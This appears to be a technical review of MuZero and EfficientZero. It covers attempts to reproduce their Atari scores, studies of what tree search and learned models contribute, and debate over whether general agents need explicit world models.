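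Working code makes replication possible, but it doesn't show that the original scores can be reached. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023), for instance, uses Gumbel MuZero to play Tic-Tac-Toe and acknowledges that it doesn't establish whether MuZero's results in Go, chess, shogi and Atari can be reproduced. AlphaZero has a stronger record of reproduction. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program created to reproduce AlphaZero's chess results, won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019. But Leela is given the rules of chess, so its success doesn't show whether results that depend on a learned model can be reproduced.

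### The attempt to reproduce MuZero's Ms. Pac-Man score

LightZero user marintoro (2024) tried to reproduce some of MuZero's Atari results in *Bad performance on long run on MsPacman and SpaceInvaders*. Scores in both games stopped improving after about 10 million frames, and marintoro ended the runs at close to 30 million. MuZero had scored 243,401 in Ms. Pac-Man, but marintoro suggested 15,000 to 20,000 as a more modest sign that the code worked. After one run per game, marintoro concluded that LightZero's code at the time probably couldn't reproduce the original results.

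The two set-ups were very different:

| | MuZero, 2019 | LightZero attempt, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames of experience | 20 billion | about 30 million |
| Residual blocks in the network | 16 | 1 |
| Screen images in each input | 32, in colour | 4, in greyscale |
| Past actions in the input | 32 | none |

A LightZero maintainer first suggested that the lack of Reanalyze was to blame. LightZero had switched it off to save computation, so the policy kept training on old search results. In the maintainers' tests, reanalyzing a quarter of the data worked about as well as reanalyzing all of it, and both beat the default. But the lack of Reanalyze can't be the whole explanation, because the original score came from the version of MuZero without it. That version trained on so much new experience that it had little need to reuse old games.

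With Reanalyze on, scores were still rising slowly at 5 million steps, or 20 million frames, when the run stopped for lack of storage space. The maintainers also tried a network with 16 blocks but saw no clear gain in the first 2 million steps. They had not tested the larger input.

This replication was under-resourced, with about 0.15% of the original frames. To count as a failed replication, it would have needed a set-up close to the original and enough data to expect a similar score. The runs show that LightZero's default settings, chosen for small amounts of data, were a poor starting point for longer training, but not whether an outsider with the full network, input and data would reach MuZero's score.

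DeepMind's evidence on repeatability is ten separate training runs on each of five Atari games, which the 2019 paper plots individually. They address the concern that a published score came from one lucky run. They can't show whether the paper and pseudocode contain everything an outsider needs to reproduce the results, because DeepMind used the same code and hardware for every run.

### EfficientZero's scores and the attempts to match them

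EfficientZero is much easier to try to reproduce. Ye and colleagues released the full code, and they report that training an agent takes 7 hours on 4 GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours per game. But their paper gives two different pairs of headline scores. The abstract and main table of the current version give a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, while the text of the results section gives 1.904 and 1.160. The second pair also appears in the abstract of the conference version, so the text was probably left over from before a revision.

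The main table gives EfficientZero's Q*bert score as 13,781.9, but the three runs listed in the appendix average 14,448.5. With 26 games, the median is the average of the two middle scores, here Pong and Q*bert, so a change in either one can easily move it. Using the appendix average would raise the median from 1.09 to about 1.12, which doesn't affect the claim that EfficientZero passed the human reference.

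EfficientZero's individual runs also vary widely. It scored 22,718, 8,096 and 20,979 in Up'n Down, where the human reference is 11,693, and 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031 in Asterix. An outsider could train one agent correctly and still score 8,000 in Up'n Down, far below the published average of 17,264.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, doesn't solve this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) compared two sets of 100 runs of DER, a model-free agent, on Atari 100k. Both sets used the same seeds, but the correlation between their results was small because GPUs don't always carry out calculations in the same way. The study also rebuilt DER and another agent from scratch because no open-source code was available. Results are therefore hard to reproduce for other agents too, not only for MuZero and its descendants.

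The length of training may matter too. EfficientZero stops collecting data after 100,000 updates but makes 20,000 more at a tenth of the learning rate. In a smaller set of experiments that ended at 100,000 updates, the complete agent scored 6,219 in Asterix, compared with 25,558 in the main results. Chance could explain some of that gap, but a replication that left out the last 20,000 updates might well score lower.

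The closest outside test is Gigglebit Studios' *EfficientZero Remastered*, a project to make EfficientZero's training more stable, with computing time donated by Stability AI. It produced agents for about $50 each. They scored well, far exceeding the human reference in Breakout, but didn't match the paper's scores. Gigglebit Studios suggested that differences in hardware and software, or a tendency among researchers to select their best results for publication, might explain the gap. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, since the project's agents usually came from a single seed. Selective reporting is also hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which covers all 26 games in the benchmark and includes many poor scores.

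Training EfficientZero took 1 to 2 days on one A100, a data-centre GPU, compared with the paper's reported 7 hours on four GPUs. That is 24 to 48 GPU-hours against 28, though the GPUs may not have been equally fast. Gigglebit Studios attributed the longer training time to EfficientZero's heavy use of CPUs, which tend to be slower per core in GPU clusters.

Other attempts stopped earlier. *Replicating multi-GPU EfficientZero Atari results* describes a user's plan to run LightZero's version of EfficientZero on every Atari game in the benchmark, using a cluster. The single-GPU program worked, but the multi-GPU one did not. This software failure provides no evidence about the algorithm's scores.

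In *SpeedyZero*, Mei, Gao and colleagues (2023) made EfficientZero's training much faster by spreading the work over several machines and changing the training method to keep it stable with large batches. *SpeedyZero* reached human-level performance on Atari in 35 minutes, using 300,000 samples, three times the Atari 100k allowance. Its sample efficiency was about the same as EfficientZero's, and its project page reports a speed-up of up to 14.5 times. These results are good evidence that EfficientZero's method works in a second system, but they are not an independent replication, because Weirui Ye, Shaohuai Liu and Yang Gao worked on both projects.

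An independent team could afford to settle whether EfficientZero's Atari results can be reproduced. Repeating all of them, with three runs on each of 26 games, would mean training 78 agents. At Gigglebit Studios' price of $50 each, that would cost about $3,900.

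## Whether planning with a learned model leads to general agents

### What search added in MuZero's own tests

In their 2019 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much MuZero's performance depended on its search, and the results differed between Go and Atari. In Go, they took a network trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move and gave it up to 10 seconds. Its play kept improving and matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Errors in the learned model did not spoil a search about 100 times longer than those used in training.

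In Atari, where training used 50 simulations per move, the average score rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100 per move, then levelled off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. Search may also have had little left to add, since an agent that took its moves straight from the policy network already played well. Training had taught the network to copy the results of past searches.

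Search may therefore be important during training even if it adds little to a finished agent. To test its role in training, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's loss with Q-learning, the model-free method that R2D2 uses to learn the value of each action directly, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Q-learning version scored about the same as R2D2 and far below MuZero. R2D2's score in the paper's main results was 42,282, about a sixth of MuZero's. The experiment covered only one game, and it changed what the network predicted as well as removing the search, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from search.

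### Where planning helps

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search more carefully. They trained MuZero on eight tasks: Ms. Pac-Man and Hero from Atari, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control tasks. Some versions used the full tree search only to compute policy targets, and others only to choose actions during training. The simplest version searched one step ahead to compute its targets and chose actions directly from its policy network. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

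| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Policy targets | 68.5% |
| Actions during training | 66.7% |
| Policy targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| All of these, and actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, by giving the network better targets to learn from and leading the agent into more useful situations. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, using search in the final test added a median of 7.4 percentage points. Only Go and Acrobot, in which a two-jointed pendulum must swing itself upright, benefited strongly from search at that stage.

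Deep search mattered less than one might expect. Agents that looked only two steps ahead still learned reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go. Running 625 simulations per move in the final test, far more than in training, lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

These results concern tasks the agent had practised. A common argument for planning is that it should help most in unfamiliar situations, where an agent can work out what to do instead of relying on habit. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moving them to new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the game's real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

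The simulator makes no errors, so the remaining weakness must lie in the policy and value estimates that guide the search. This is a problem for the argument that planning makes agents general, because the search does badly in a new situation if those estimates don't carry over to it, and the agent may not need the model if they do.

This conclusion may not hold for all agents, however. Each of these agents learned a single task, and most of the tasks were predictable and fully visible. With long practice on one such task, a policy network can learn what a search would find.

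### What the model gets wrong

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model's accuracy directly. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted with the rewards the environment would really give:

error = | Σₖ₌₁ʰ γᵏ⁻¹ (uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ) |

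The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with sequence length, even when the actions came from the agent's own current behaviour. It was larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents reached later. This seriously limits planning, which is supposed to find better policies before the agent has tried them.

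He et al. removed the value network from the search and estimated values with random play inside the model, to test how well the model alone could support planning. They ran this search first with the policy network guiding it, then with every action equally probable. The unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guided search outperformed the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than a search with the true dynamics did, and it never beat the policy network in Breakout.

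The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This limits how far the search can depart from what the agent already does. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent policies and values. Search also contributed in their experiments, since the complete MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments. They caution that the findings may not apply to models trained with extra losses, such as EfficientZero's.

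MuZero's ability to search so deeply in Go is surprising if its model is this unreliable. To look for an explanation, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder alongside MuZero to turn its latent states back into boards and screens. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate for a few steps ahead and blurred by step 20. In the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred or vanished sooner. The Atari predictions stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the length over which MuZero trains its model.

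This is partly because the search averages many value estimates. Suppose a move is worth 0.5, and four positions below it receive estimates of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Each estimate is wrong, but the average is exactly 0.5. Guei and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in Go, where averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the errors were consistently biased in one direction, though these errors stayed within a limited range.

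Averaging can't remove an error that favours one move over another. This may be why larger searches had different effects in different games. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The agents were small and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, and the Ms. Pac-Man agent scored about 4,500, so search may become harmful at a different point for a full-sized MuZero.

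The decoder also showed what happens when a search continues past the end of a game. In Gomoku, the tree contained impossible positions in which White completed a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards became blurry, but the predicted values still favoured the real winner and remained accurate for about ten steps after the game ended.

### A guarantee for linear control

Neither study can say whether learning from rewards alone is sound in principle. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, proved that it is for one classical problem. A hidden state x changes according to

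xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

where u is now the control input and w is random noise. The controller sees only noisy measurements of x and tries to minimize a cost that depends on the squares of the state and the control. Tian and colleagues' method learns a latent state and its dynamics by predicting costs, much as MuZero predicts rewards and values. With T steps of data, the learned controller's average cost exceeds the best possible cost by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors.

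In their proof, Tian and colleagues also identified a risk in training a model to predict only one step ahead. If the cost is a² + b², the states (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both cost 25, since rotating a state doesn't change its cost. A dynamics function could therefore return a rotated version of the right state and still predict the next cost perfectly. The mistake would appear only when the model used that state to predict a further step. MuZero avoids this by training over several steps, while they add a calculation that corrects the rotation of the predicted states.

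Because it learns from costs, the method needs more data than standard ones that learn from measurements. A cost is a single number, whereas a measurement can contain many. The guarantee covers only stable linear systems, for which a formula gives the best control, so tree search is unnecessary.

### MuZero outside games

At the end of the 2019 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero would help bring planning to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. Earlier in the paper, they gave robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as examples.

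Video compression was an early test. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov et al., 2022) used MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video while keeping the whole file within a size limit. The agent's reward depended on whether it beat its own past results on the same video. At equal quality, its files were on average 6.28% smaller than those from the standard encoder's rate control. This shows that the method can be useful outside games, but choosing one setting for each frame is a narrow task with a clear score, so success at it is weak evidence of generality.

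### Whether a general agent needs a world model

Arguments about generality are often conflated because researchers use "world model" in different ways, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. MuZero's model is explicit under the distinction in Oh's *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), which separates explicit models, which an agent can run forward to simulate the future, from implicit ones, in which knowledge of how the world behaves is spread through a network with no separate dynamics function.

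A general agent might need a world model without needing an explicit one. Even if the model should be explicit, the agent might not have to search it before every action.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a formal argument that some world model is necessary. Their agent receives goals made up of a series of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a series. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that the agent's choices then reveal the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

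√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. So an agent that can pursue goals this long must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it succeeds only half as often as it could.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices between goals. For example, a lever might open a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, the probability must be close to 0.3. Repeating this for other actions and states recovers a model of the whole environment from the agent's behaviour alone.

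Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this favours explicit designs such as MuZero. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means having no world model. The second is weaker, because if a capable agent acquires an implicit model anyway, a designer might reasonably leave it to do so. They give other reasons for building the model explicitly, including sample efficiency and easier inspection, but the theorem doesn't prove those advantages. They also state that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a model,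 not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which can act perfectly without revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. The original proof also assumed that the agent sees the full state and never randomizes its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough.

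The theorem doesn't apply to MuZero, because each trained network is trained to maximize one fixed reward. Its latent state can omit anything that doesn't affect that reward. An agent that must accept new goals can't omit as much, since a detail that is irrelevant to one goal may matter for another. This makes it hard for a more general agent to keep the simplification that made MuZero's model practical.

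### Whether the model must be explicit and searched

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposes an agent that also plans with a learned model but trains it differently. The agent uses a world model to predict the results of possible action sequences and chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The model learns by predicting a representation of what comes next, without reconstructing every pixel or needing a reward. This would give it much more to learn from than MuZero's few numbers per step, and the same model could serve many goals. EfficientZero's consistency loss also trains its model to predict a representation of the next observation, but its agent still learns for one reward at a time.

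Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents also have an explicit model, but they use it only for training and don't search it before acting. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV3 with the same settings on very different tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Dreamer is good evidence that an agent can benefit from an explicit model without searching it before acting, which fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that planning contributes most during training.

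*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) describes DiscoRL, a DeepMind project in which a program learned an update rule, the procedure for changing an agent after each experience, from the results of many agents in many environments. Agents trained with this rule outperformed MuZero on Atari without a tree search, so the highest Atari scores don't require MuZero's combination of an explicit dynamics function and search. The agents may still have an implicit model, because they learn predictions whose meaning the designers did not specify.

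The strongest general agents in late 2026 are language models trained with reinforcement learning. They start with broad knowledge gained from text and other data, while MuZero learns each game from scratch. Schrittwieser has also turned to language models. In the blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), he extrapolated from their recent progress and predicted that they would be able to work independently for a full working day by mid-2026.

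The rise of these agents is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. Language models' scores rose sharply over the following months.

General-purpose language models now work out unknown rules through play, across games they were not individually trained to play. This is close to the problem MuZero was built to solve, so their success weakens the case that a general agent needs a separately trained dynamics function like MuZero's. It is weaker evidence about whether such an agent needs search, because these models can reason through several options before acting, which may partly substitute for a tree search, and their developers do not fully disclose how the models search during training or use.
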